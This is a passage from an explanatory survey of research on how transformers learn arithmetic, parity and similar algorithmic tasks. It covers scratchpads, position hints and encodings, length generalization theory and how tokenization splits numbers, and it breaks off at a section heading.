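Reversal therefore hurt GPT-3 only on subtraction and helped it on addition. Lee and colleagues blame the harm on the model's tendency to write arithmetic the usual way. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detailed scratchpad is also unfamiliar and gave by far the best results in every row. The scratchpad may have worked because its individual steps, such as 8+7+0=15, look like sums the model had already learned.

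### Steps as hard as the problem

Steps help only if the model can learn each of them. Lee and colleagues showed this with two detailed scratchpads for subtraction, which differ in how they handle a negative result. For 128−367, they go roughly like this:

```
Subtract first
  units: 8-7=1
  tens: 2-6+10=6, borrow 1
  hundreds: 1-3-1=-3
  -300+61=-239

Compare first
  128<367, so 128-367=-(367-128)
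  units: 7-8+10=9, borrow 1
  tens: 6-2-1=3
  hundreds: 3-1=2
  -239
```

The method most people learn at school, comparing the two numbers first, did considerably worse. In most of its errors, the model got the comparison wrong but did the rest of the subtraction correctly. The comparison is a single prediction that may depend on all six digits, since numbers such as 367 and 368 differ only in the last. The other method doesn't require such a prediction. Its last line only combines numbers that are already written out, although it looks awkward to a person.

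Scratchpads for sine and square root ran into the same problem throughout. For square roots, Lee and colleagues wrote out Newton's method, which starts from a rough guess and improves it repeatedly:

xₙ = ½ (xₙ₋₁ + x / xₙ₋₁)

Every step of the square root scratchpad contains a division with several decimals, which may be no easier than the square root itself. The sine scratchpad has the same weakness because its steps involve raising decimals to powers. These scratchpads helped the small model only a little. The sine scratchpad slightly hurt Davinci, lowering the share of its answers within 0.005 of the correct value from 85.5 percent in the plain format to 72.8 percent.

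A correct answer at the end of a scratchpad is weak evidence that the model relied on the steps it wrote. Lee and colleagues replaced the answer digits, the carries, or both in the short scratchpad with random values and left the final answers correct. The model needed more examples than it did with correct steps, so the correct steps had been useful. But with enough examples it reached full accuracy anyway, because it learned to ignore the steps and work out the answer from the question.

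This success is a little surprising because the plain format also puts the highest digit first and never reached full accuracy. Perhaps the model used the extra forward passes to prepare the answer internally, though filler dots did little for parity.

### Measuring how much of the input a prediction needs

It would be useful to know before training whether a problem needs steps, and whether a given set of steps is fine enough. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number k for which some set S of k input tokens satisfies

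I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ

for some constant c. Y is the answer, X[S] is the chosen tokens, n is the length of the input, and P̂ is a tally of how often each token occurs in it. I is mutual information, the measure that Zhao and colleagues used for digits. In other words, the degree is the number of tokens one has to look at, besides the tally, before the answer becomes even slightly more predictable.

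Their main example is a puzzle about arrows between points. The input might be

```
a>x; n>y; q>a; t>n; y>t; x>q; a?t
```

and the question is whether the arrows lead from a to t. They don't, since they go from a to x to q and back to a. In this puzzle, the arrows always form either two separate loops of n arrows each or one big loop of 2n, and in the big loop the two points in question are n arrows apart. Every point has one arrow in and one arrow out. Any n−1 arrows look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least n.

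Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million weights on this puzzle, and the training they needed rose roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed from n=7 onward, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples per step. When the arrows were drawn at random, a transformer soon answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time. It had apparently learned a shortcut, such as checking whether the two points had many arrows, which makes a connection more likely.

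They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing exactly when the degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove that training fails when the degree doesn't stay constant, but only for one variant of the puzzle and under technical assumptions.

For parity over k hidden bits, where k is at most half the length of the string, the degree is k, because any k−1 of the bits give no information about the answer. With running parities as intermediate steps, the degree is 2. But the degree doesn't reflect the difficulty of ordinary parity, in which every bit counts. The number of ones determines the answer, so the degree is as low as it can be, yet transformers fail to learn the problem on long strings. The sensitivity of the answer to each bit explains this failure better.

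### Letting the model invent its own steps

Giving a model room for a scratchpad and scoring only its final answer saves the work of preparing steps, but training doesn't discover what to write. Abbe and colleagues call this setup an agnostic scratchpad and extend their proof to cover it. The scratchpad provides memory and computing time, but a model with random weights initially writes nothing useful in it. To improve, the model would need some small change in its scratchpad to make the answer slightly more accurate. No small set of input tokens helps predict the answer, so small changes make no difference and training gets no signal about how to use the scratchpad.

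*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes how models can learn intermediate steps without being shown them. It trains single-layer transformers by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own steps and is rewarded for those that lead to a correct answer. The problem is again to follow a path, this time along one of two chains. When the training data contained simple examples, the models learned to go through the chain link by link. With chains of size 12, they got 99.3 percent of test problems right, and in 94.2 percent they did so by following the chain.

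This is consistent with the barrier. On a simple example the answer depends on only a few tokens, so even a poor scratchpad is presumably right often enough for the reward to provide a signal. The model can then apply what it has learned to harder examples. The missing signal can therefore come from supervised steps or from a suitable mix of easy and hard problems.

### Why good steps can still fail on longer problems

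For the puzzle with the arrows, Abbe and colleagues designed a scratchpad that lists the points along the path. In the example above it is

```
a>x>q>a; 0
```

where 0 means that there is no connection. This lowers the degree to 3, and a transformer learns the puzzle easily. They then tested whether the model could follow longer paths. All the puzzles had 24 arrows, so the length of the question stayed the same, but the path took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. The model was soon perfect on the training puzzles and failed on the others. It had tied its method to the number of steps it had seen.

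Lee and colleagues saw something similar in addition. A model trained with the detailed scratchpad on sums of up to three digits treated 8465 as 846 when asked for 8465+3541. Even when they supplied all the intermediate steps, so that the model only had to copy out the result, 12006, it wrote 1206.

Listing every step leaves the model free to base the next one on the whole history, including how long it is. The inductive scratchpad of Abbe and colleagues prevents this. It suits problems that one can solve by applying the same rule again and again to some current state:

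s[i] = g(Q, s[i−1])

Q is the question, s[i] is the state after i steps, and g is the rule. In the puzzle, the state is just the current point. The method changes the scratchpad in three ways:

1. One special token separates the question from the states, and another separates each state from the next.
2. While the model writes a new state, a mask on its attention hides every earlier state except the last.
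3. The program renumbers the positions, so that the last state always seems to come directly after the question.

The twelfth step then looks the same to the model as the second. The model can't count the steps it has taken, so it has to learn the rule.

With this scratchpad, a model trained on 6-step paths could also follow the 12-step ones. Models trained on parity with up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55, depending on the random starting weights. For adding numbers, one version went from 10 digits in training to 18, and another from 4 to 26. The parity format and the 18-digit version also put random spaces into the question, and the 26-digit version added random tokens to it, so the scratchpad alone doesn't account for these gains. The method also requires someone to work out a state that contains everything needed for the next step.

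Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, get a similar gain on parity with ordinary attention, by changing what the steps record. Their scratchpad contains only the changes in the running parity and skips the zeros. For 1101, it is

```
E O E O
```

with E for even and O for odd. It starts with E, for no ones at all, and switches once for every 1 in the string. To decide whether to go on, the model only has to check whether the scratchpad already has more tokens than the string has ones. That is a comparison of two counts, which attention can make by averaging. In a standard scratchpad, the model has to look up one particular bit at every step, and on a longer string that bit may be in a place it has never had to look.

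They trained a 25-million-weight model from scratch on strings of up to 30 bits. With the standard scratchpad it failed on longer strings, and with the new one it remained accurate up to 60. (These results come from the best three of the training runs, so they are more favorable than an average run would be.)

In theory, a transformer that writes out steps can carry out any computation, while one that answers immediately is limited to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Kraus and colleagues also prove that, under an idealized model of training, a transformer that writes out steps is limited to TC⁰ too if its vocabulary is fixed and the steps must be of a kind that provably generalizes to longer inputs. It regains the extra power if the vocabulary grows with the input, so that each position can have its own label. Index hints, which mark the place of each digit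 or bit, are a practical version of these labels.

### Steps for models that already know a lot

Recording intermediate values also helped pretrained models. Kraus and colleagues tested three open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They gave each model code that repeatedly reassigns variables and asked for the final values without any working. All three did much better when a comment beside each line gave the old and new values, as in "node_b: 1 -> 0", even though nobody had trained them on this format.

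Pretrained models may also need fewer steps. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) further trained large language models on written-out solutions and found that they learned more effectively, and from fewer solutions, when whole stretches of the text were removed. Its explanation is that many steps are redundant and the model can fill in the gaps from what it already knows. The small parity models of Amiri and colleagues had no such knowledge and could skip only about two steps in three. How finely to divide a problem therefore depends on the model as well as the problem, so some training methods remove steps gradually as the model improves.

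## Marking positions so that a method carries over to longer problems

The model of Lee and colleagues that treated 8465 as 846 could add digits, but it failed to find the fourth one.

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) split addition into two steps. For each digit of the answer, a model has to find the two digits with the same place value in the question, then add them and any carry. The second step has only 200 cases (ten values for each digit and two for the carry), all of which appear in short sums, but the first step has new cases whenever the numbers get longer.

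Suppose a model adds two n-digit numbers, with both numbers and the answer written units digit first. For each digit of the answer, the model needs one digit from each number. The digit from the second number is always n tokens back from the end of the text so far, and the digit from the first is always 2n+1 tokens back. These distances are 40 and 81 for 40-digit numbers, but 100 and 201 for 100-digit numbers. If a model was trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, its training never required it to use a token 201 positions back, and doesn't determine how it will behave at that distance.

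The errors fit this account. When Zhou, Alon and colleagues gave 11-digit sums to models trained on up to 10 digits, the models often added the digits next to the right ones. Writing the digits to be added side by side, as in A₁B₁, A₂B₂, A₃B₃, didn't help. The errors then fell in neighboring places of the answer, because the model still had to find which pair it had reached.

### Labels beside the digits

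Index hints let a model find a digit by its label instead of its distance. A marker stands before every digit, and digits of the same place value have the same marker:

```
Plain             42+39=81
Hints             a4b2+a3b9=a8b1
Hints, reversed   a4b2+a3b9=b1a8
```

In the last version, the model first writes b. It then finds the digits after the earlier b's, 2 and 9, and writes 1. Next it writes a, finds 4 and 3, adds them and the carry, and writes 8. It never has to count tokens. Even simple transformers reliably learn this kind of search, in which attention finds an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves the token after it. Researchers call the mechanism an induction head.

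Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), a different group, introduced the format in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* Nogueira, Jiang and Lin had already put position markers into arithmetic problems in 2021, in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*. Their models could solve somewhat longer sums than those in training, but only with three billion weights and with the digits of each number reversed.

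In this format, both numbers in a sum must have the same number of digits, so the shorter one gets zeros in front, and both get an extra zero in case the answer is longer. For example, 88+842 becomes a0b0c8d8+a0b8c4d2. The model also has to write the hints itself, in the right order, including hints for places that no training sum reached. Zhou, Alon and colleagues therefore used a fixed list of 102 hints, just long enough for 100-digit sums with their extra zero, and started each example at a random point in it. Training then covers the whole list, though no single example uses more than 41 hints.

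Hints nearly double the number of tokens, and whoever inserts them lines up the columns for the model. A model that can add long numbers with hints has learned column addition that doesn't depend on length, but it hasn't learned to line up the columns itself.

### A conjecture about short programs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a general rule for when a transformer can solve longer problems than it was trained on. They conjecture that a transformer trained until it is nearly perfect on short problems will probably also solve longer ones if three conditions hold:

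1. **Realizability.** A single transformer, with the same weights at every length, can compute the correct next token.
2. **Simplicity.** A short program in a language called RASP-L can do so too.
3. **Diversity.** The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then goes wrong on longer inputs.

RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what the layers of a transformer can do. Each line takes at most one layer. This is the whole program for sorting a list:

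```
next_token = kqv(x, x, x, gt, reduction='min')
```

The function kqv stands for an attention layer. At each position, it compares the current token with every token so far. Here it keeps the tokens that are greater than the current one (gt) and returns the smallest of them (min). Take the list 4, 12, 3, 7, followed by a separator that counts as less than any number. At the separator, the smallest greater token is 3, so the program writes 3. The smallest token greater than 3 is 4, then comes 7, then 12. Nothing in the program mentions the length of the list, so it works for any length. (The lists contain no repeated numbers.)

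Programs in RASP-L can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They can check which of two positions comes first and move to the next or previous position, but they can't do arithmetic with positions, such as halving one to find the middle of a question. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues ruled out such arithmetic because position information that supports it over 20 tokens may not support it over 50. Ordinary addition breaks this rule because finding the matching digits takes arithmetic with positions, which hints make unnecessary.

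They tested the conjecture on small transformers trained from scratch, usually with 20 runs per experiment, and reported the median. They filled the model's input window with several examples at a time and shifted them at random, so that every position got some training.

| Task | Example | Short program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2 5 > 2 3 4 5 | yes | trained up to 60, nearly perfect up to 150 |
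| Most frequent symbol | a b b c b a c b > b | yes | trained up to 10, 50 percent correct at 60 |
| Sorting | 4 12 3 7 > 3 4 7 12 | yes | trained up to 35, good at 50 |
| Copying without repeats | a c d b > a c d b | yes | trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Copying with two symbols | a b a a b > a b a a b | none found | failed |
| Addition | 42+39=81 | none found | no better than chance at 5 tokens beyond training |
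| Parity | 1 1 0 1 > 1 | none found | no better than chance at 5 tokens beyond training |

The two copying tasks isolate the problem of finding which symbol to copy next. When all the symbols are different, each one marks its own position, so after writing c the model can find the earlier c and copy the symbol after it. When there are only two symbols, a may be followed by a in one place and by b in another, so the model has to keep track of how far along the string it is.

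The third condition also matters. When all its training sequences had the same length, the counting model learned nothing that carried over to longer problems. Presumably it could then learn when to stop from the length alone and ignore the number it was supposed to reach.

Simplicity here means simplicity for a transformer, which can be surprising. In another experiment, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained a transformer to say whether 20 bits were all ones. In training, zeros appeared only among the first 15 bits, so the model could have ignored the last five. It still got every test right when the zero was among the last five. A single attention step can search for a zero anywhere, and leaving out some positions would take extra work.

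One test suggests that the trained models behave like the program, though the paper doesn't claim that their weights resemble it. Given random numbers in place of a proper count, the counting models still nearly always wrote one more than the last number. On long sequences, they failed mostly by stopping too early.

One weakness of the conjecture is that "none found" means only that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues couldn't write a short program, and finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable. They also concede that some of the language's restrictions look contrived.

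### Long carry chains

With hints and a reversed answer, addition does have a RASP-L program. It works roughly like this:

1. Each digit of the second number finds its partner in the first number through the hint they share, and the program adds the two. These column sums are ready before the answer begins.
2. To write a hint, the program moves one place along from the previous hint.
3. To write a digit, it finds the column sum with the current hint.
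4. It adds a carry if the previous column's sum was more than 9, or if that sum was exactly 9 and the answer digit written there was 0.
5. It writes the last digit of the result.

The fourth step works because a column that adds up to 9 shows a 0 in the answer only if a carry came in, so the answer so far records the carries.

When the answer starts with the highest digit, the program has to skip any run of columns that add up to 9, find the first column that doesn't, and check whether it adds up to more than 9. The program can do this without a loop, but it is much longer.

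Zhou, Bradley and colleagues compared the two orders on 50-digit sums, some with random digits and some harder ones with the longest possible carry chain, as in 381+619=1000. With hints, models trained on shorter random sums could do the random 50-digit sums in either order. On the harder sums, most of the models with reversed answers were perfect once the training sums went beyond 40 digits, while the models with plain answers failed.

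This failure comes from the third condition. Long carry chains hardly ever occur in random sums, so a model that looks only a few columns ahead fits the training data almost perfectly. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues then chose the length of the carry chain first, with every length from zero to the full length of the number equally likely, and filled in the digits to match. Trained on these sums, the models with plain answers could do the hard 50-digit sums too. A model can therefore learn to add long numbers in the plain order, but only if looking a few columns ahead isn't enough to fit the training data.

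### Hints in a scratchpad

Parity needs intermediate steps as well as hints, because a single pass can't update the running parity bit by bit. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used this format for the string 00110:

```
a0b0c1d1e0 > + c- d+
```

The plus sign means even parity and the minus sign means odd. The scratchpad starts with even parity, then lists the hint for each 1 in the string, followed by the new parity. The last sign is the answer. Some of the models trained on strings of up to 30 bits had perfect accuracy on 50-bit strings, as did all of those trained on up to 40 bits. Kraus and colleagues later achieved a similar result without hints by writing only the changes in parity.

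A shorter scratchpad gave the number of ones modulo 10 and then the parity, so the model had to do all the counting in one step. The model learned this format more slowly than the longer one, and what it learned didn't carry over to longer strings.

Intermediate steps can even make an easy problem hard. The program for finding the most frequent symbol is three lines long: at each position, count the matching symbols so far, find the position with the highest count, and return its symbol. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained models to write out intermediate results in sorted order before answering. This has no short RASP-L program, though it looks helpful to a person. These models learned more slowly and did worse on longer inputs. They also got fewer final answers right, so the errors were not limited to the extra text. Listing the symbols in order of appearance instead had a similar effect.

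### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained models on numbers of about 40 digits that generalized to 50. Zhou, Alon and colleagues got from 40 digits to 100 by combining hints and reversed numbers with a different position encoding, the part of a transformer that represents each token's position. Several kinds of position encoding are in use. In the table, i is the position of the current token and j is the position of an earlier one.

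| Encoding | How it conveys position |
|---|---|
| Absolute | adds a list of numbers to each token, fixed or learned for each position |
| None | adds nothing, though a network can infer some position information because each token sees only earlier ones |
| RoPE | rotates the numbers that attention compares, so that the result depends on the distance i−j |
| ALiBi | lowers the attention score by r(i−j) |
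| KerpleLog | lowers the attention score by r₁ log(1 + r₂(i−j)), with r₁ and r₂ learned |
| FIRE | changes the attention score by f(ψ(i−j) / ψ(max(L, i))), where ψ(x) = log(cx + 1), f is a small learned network, and c and L are learned |

In FIRE, the distance i−j is never greater than i, so the fraction always lies between 0 and 1. The input to the function f therefore stays within the range used in training, however long the text is.

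They also used randomized positions, which label the tokens with increasing random numbers, such as 3, 8, 9, 15, instead of 1, 2, 3, 4. The numbers are drawn from a range that extends beyond the longest test, so the model doesn't encounter new position numbers when it gets a longer problem.

The model had 25 million weights and trained from scratch on 30 million random sums of 1 to 40 digits. In the best of ten runs, it got more than 98 percent of 100-digit sums entirely right. That is about one wrong digit in 5,000. With RoPE, KerpleLog or no position encoding, even the best run was noticeably less accurate beyond 60 digits.

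Without hints, every position encoding failed on longer sums. The models with FIRE and with no encoding did badly even on 40-digit sums, which were in their training data. Hints still helped when the numbers weren't reversed. In that order, FIRE did about as well as RoPE did with reversed numbers, but FIRE's accuracy fell beyond 60 digits.

The other techniques helped or hurt depending on the encoding. Randomized positions improved FIRE greatly but made KerpleLog much worse. Random gaps between the digits helped RoPE and KerpleLog slightly but harmed the other two. A format that fails with one position encoding may therefore work with another.

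Longer training sums helped more than one might expect:

| Longest sum in training | Longest sum the model could do |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 |
| 20 digits | 25 |
| 30 digits | 45 |
| 40 digits | 100 |

Making the model larger didn't help much. With FIRE position encodings, a model with five million weights reached 80 percent accuracy on 100-digit sums, and one with 268 million did worse.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues conclude that carries aren't a major obstacle, because errors were about as common in sums without carries as in sums with them. But they tested on random sums, and a carry passes through three or more columns in a row in only about one random 100-digit sum in twenty, so their result doesn't show that the model could handle the longest chains of carries.

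### What one failed run proves

The 98 percent came from the best run. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order, with different random starting weights. After 10,000 steps, all ten had almost no training loss and were perfect on sums of the trained lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely.

They also trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five orderings of the data. The ordering made a large difference even when the starting weights were the same, although some starting weights did well with almost any ordering. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run. Weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, made success slightly more likely but didn't remove the variation.

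So a single failed run is weak evidence that a format doesn't work. If three in ten runs succeed with some format, one run will fail 70 percent of the time, but ten runs will all fail only about 3 percent of the time. Only testing on longer problems can show which runs fail, because the training loss is the same for all of them.

Reporting the best of many runs can mislead in the other direction, because it shows that training can find a solution but not how often it does. Studies are also hard to compare because they summarize their runs differently. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues usually reported the median of 20 runs; Zhou, Alon and colleagues reported the best of five or ten; and Kraus and colleagues reported the best three of their runs.

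### Changing the model instead of the text

The same labels can go into the position encoding, so the text needs no extra tokens. Abacus embeddings (McLeish and colleagues, 2024) encode each digit's position within its number. Position coupling (Cho and colleagues, 2024) gives digits of the same place value the same position number. However, someone has to decide in advance which tokens belong together, and using these methods means changing the network. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, describe both as designed specifically for certain arithmetic problems.

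The proposed method uses a looped transformer without position labels. The model runs the same block of layers as many times as the problem requires and feeds the original question back in each time. It produces the whole answer at the end instead of one token at a time. It can copy a string of n symbols by shifting the string one place n times. Each shift requires attending only to the neighboring token, whereas an ordinary transformer has to attend across a distance that grows with the string.

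Binary addition works in a similar way. In each round, the network adds every column without carrying, notes which columns produce a carry, and moves the carries along by one place. For 011+001 (3+1):

| Round | Column sums without carries | Carries, moved one place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 000 |

After the last round there are no carries left, and the answer is 100 in binary, or 4. Fan and colleagues describe this kind of loop as a possible solution. They didn't teach the model the intermediate results.

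After training on problems with fewer than 20 digits, the looped model stayed nearly perfect on parity problems with more than 40 bits. On binary addition and copying bits, it was almost perfect on problems ten digits beyond the training range, where ordinary transformers failed. It needed no hints, and the digits of the sums were in the usual order.

But the training data has to include the number of rounds for each problem, which depends on its length, and the main tests also give the model the correct number. Fan and colleagues found that the model could instead choose when to stop by picking the round where it was most confident. Applied to one problem at a time, this worked well on tasks such as addition, where extra rounds don't change the answer, and less well on tasks where they do.

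A scratchpad can also keep the relevant digits close at hand. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues write each step as a slightly changed copy of the previous one, in imitation of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. For 258+67, the text is

```
258+67 | 25i+6h(1,5) | 2f+g(1,25) | c+^(0,325) | 325
```

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the two digits the model is currently adding. In the first step, i and h are 8 and 7, and the parentheses give the carry, 1, and the answer so far, 5. The next step drops both digits, so the digits to be added are always at the ends of the two numbers. The sign ^ means a number has no digits left.

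The model still has to copy each line correctly, so Hou and colleagues used an encoding called Hard-ALiBi. It limits some attention heads (the parts of a layer that each search the text separately) to the last few tokens, and lets the others attend to every token but without position information. A model with 150 million weights, trained from scratch on sums of up to 50 digits, got 98 percent of 100-digit sums right. Results varied among the five runs, though less than with the recipe of Zhou, Alon and colleagues.

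The method applies to any problem that a Turing machine can solve, which is its main advantage over hints made for addition. But it needs far more text, something like 15,000 tokens for a 100-digit sum versus about 200 with hints.

### From the conjecture to proofs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalized the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They use C-RASP, a language whose programs can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. For example, a program can check whether a string has more a's than b's by comparing two counts. Programs can use position only through a fixed short distance, such as "the token just before", or a repeating pattern, such as "every second token".

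If a C-RASP program solves a problem, an idealized learner can be proved to handle inputs twice as long as those in training, once the training inputs are long enough. The proof doesn't give that length. It also assumes that the learner sees every input up to the training length and picks nearly the simplest transformer that fits them all, and real training does neither.

Unlike RASP-L, the new framework can also be used to prove that a problem lies outside the guarantee. In the kind of transformer that the theorem covers, only about C log N bits of information can pass from the first half of a 2N-symbol input to the second, where C doesn't depend on N. Copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires passing all N of them, so these transformers can't do it once N is large enough. Adding a number A in the first half to a number B in the second also requires passing all of A, because A can be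 recovered from B and A+B.

The framework predicted the experimental results well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic problems and 17 sets of strings defined by simple rules, using inputs of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The models succeeded on the longer strings for the 13 sets where the researchers had found a C-RASP program, and failed for the four where they had proved that none exists. One of those four sets has a very simple rule, that the last symbol other than e must be a b.

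Parity has no C-RASP program, but parity restricted to strings with at most 2k ones has one for any k. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will succeed on the restricted version, but they fail even when k is moderate. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, attribute this failure to the size of the program.

Their program for bounded parity lists each possible even number of ones, from 0, 2 and 4 up to 2k, so it has 51 clauses when k is 50. A program that checks whether a string has more than 50 ones needs just one comparison, and its length grows only with the number of digits in the threshold.

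Zetzsche and colleagues prove that, for two restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of training examples needed grows at most exponentially with the size of the program. The previous bound was doubly exponential. They show that if two programs of a given size ever give different outputs, they do so on some string with a short description, such as "a thousand a's, then a b". A learner that tries every program therefore needs to see only strings with short descriptions.

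The bound grows polynomially with k for checking whether a string has more than k ones, but exponentially for bounded parity. In the experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly to longer strings on the first task and failed on the second. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that bounded parity needs that many examples. But it helps explain why the original conjecture specifies a "short" program, since a long one may be useless in practice.

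C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols, but a fixed set of labels runs out as problems get longer. Kraus and colleagues therefore use an extension of C-RASP, in which a program can check whether two labels match, to prove that a growing set of labels lifts the limits on written-out steps. A real model reads only a limited amount of text, so it needs only a limited number of labels. If it can read N tokens, N/2 labels are enough to give every symbol its own label.

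Labels alone don't identify a variable's current value if the variable changes several times in a chain of reasoning, because all its entries have the same label and the model has to find the latest one. This is the same difficulty as finding the last symbol other than e. Kraus and colleagues avoid it by recording changes, such as "0 to 1", instead of values. The model can then find the current value by counting, because a variable that starts at 0 is now 1 exactly when the changes from 0 to 1 outnumber those from 1 to 0.

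The tests of both ideas used small models trained from scratch on problems that require tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. With labels, models trained on up to 30 rearrangements could handle about 1.7 times as many, and recording changes improved this further.

Labels also generally improved the accuracy of three open pretrained models from 2024 and early 2025, with no further training, and the gain was larger on longer problems. Kraus and colleagues gave the models five worked examples in the prompt, with or without labels, and asked them to follow rearrangements or evaluate logical formulas. Without labels, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they stopped following the instructions. Kraus and colleagues used ordinary numbers as labels because they couldn't add new symbols to a trained model's vocabulary.

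## Choosing how numbers and words are split into tokens

Most of the small addition models described so far read and write one digit at a time. Many large language models don't, because their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often puts several digits into one token. Such a model receives 945 as a single token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and has to learn from examples that this token is related to 944, or to 9, 4 and 5.

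### How a tokenizer cuts a number

Most tokenizers use a version of byte pair encoding, which began as a way to compress data. The builders start with a large sample of text and a vocabulary of single characters (strictly speaking, bytes). A program then repeats two steps:

1. Count how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in the sample.
2. Add the most common pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and merge that pair wherever it occurs.

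The tokenizer stops adding merges when its vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance. It splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

This procedure does not account for place value. Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3's tokenizer had tokens for only some three-digit numbers, with no clear pattern, so it split four-digit numbers in several different ways. Many developers have since added a rule for splitting numbers. The table combines lists of models from Singh and Strouse, Baeumel and colleagues, and *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026).

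| Rule for numbers | Some models that use it | 8302080 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 | depends on the merges |
| One digit per token | PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma, Gemini 2.5 | 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 |
| Up to three digits, from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 | 830 208 0 |

*IGC* (2025) describes a drawback of splitting numbers into tokens from the left, as Llama 3.1 does. The highest digit always starts a token, but the units digit's position within its token depends on the length of the number. The units digit is a token by itself in 8302080, the second digit of a token in 83020800, and the third in 830208000.

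### The same sum, cut from the left and from the right

Singh and Strouse use the sum 8302080+3529456=11831536:

```
From the left        From the right
   830 208 0             8 302 080
 + 352 945 6           + 3 529 456
 = 118 315 36          = 11 831 536
```

When digits are grouped from the right, each answer token is the sum of the two tokens above it: 080+456 is 536, 302+529 is 831, and 8+3 is 11. Other sums may require adding a carry of 1, but nothing else.

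With groups from the left, the first pair gives 830+352=1182. The second gives 208+945=1153, which leaves 153 and carries 1 to make the first result 1183. The last pair gives 6. The correct answer is 11831536, which the tokenizer splits into 118, 315 and 36. The final 3 of 1183 falls in the second token, and the final 3 of 153 falls in the third. To write 315, a model therefore has to combine the end of one group's sum with the beginning of the next.

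The groups don't line up because the answer has an extra digit. If the second number were 1529456, the answer would be 9831536, which splits into 983 153 6, and the groups would line up.

### What commas did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

OpenAI's interface accepts text, not tokens, so Singh and Strouse changed how digits were grouped into tokens by adding commas to the numbers, as in 8,302,080. No token in the models' vocabulary contains both a digit and a comma, so each comma forces a token boundary. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

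The familiarity of commas in large numbers doesn't seem to explain the gain, because spaces, periods, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well, and hardly anyone writes 8#302#080. The extra forward passes that come with more tokens don't seem to explain it either. Singh and Strouse put separators in the wrong places, as in 830,208,0, which adds just as many tokens. GPT-3.5 did no better than without separators, and often worse, sometimes because it "corrected" a number by adding zeros. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs also failed to close the gap.

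A larger test on GPT-3.5 located the errors. It had 1,300 sums, 100 for each possible combination of lengths.

| Length of the answer | Sums | Correct without commas |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the longer number in the question | 900 | 844 (94 percent) |
| One digit longer | 400 | 33 (8.25 percent) |

With commas, the model got all but 25 of the 1,300 right.

In the second row, GPT-3.5 always got the first three digits right. In every failure except two unusable answers, it got the fourth digit wrong, and sometimes later digits too. The fourth digit is the one that moves from the first group into the answer's second token, like the 3 in 315. The model seems to have guessed this digit. Its probabilities were spread almost as widely as in an even guess among ten tokens, and just as widely when it was right. Its success rate of 8.25 percent is also close to the 10 percent expected from guessing.

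Misaligned digit groups within the question did much less harm. In 600 of the 900 sums in the first row, the two numbers had different lengths, so splitting them from the left misaligned their digits. Even if all 56 errors in that row came from those sums, GPT-3.5 got more than 90 percent of them right. It could apparently handle misalignment between the two numbers in the question, but not between the question and the answer.

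The number of carries had no clear effect on accuracy, but carries between tokens accounted for most of the remaining errors. With or without commas, nearly all of these wrong answers were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token arrives.

GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the worked examples repeated the question with commas before answering it, the model did the same and was nearly as accurate as when the original question had commas. So it had the necessary skill but didn't apply it within the forward pass that wrote the answer. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less.

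Singh and Strouse repeated the main test on later OpenAI models. The gap stayed as large in two later versions of GPT-3.5, shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward split into tokens, and they presume that GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't published the sizes.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

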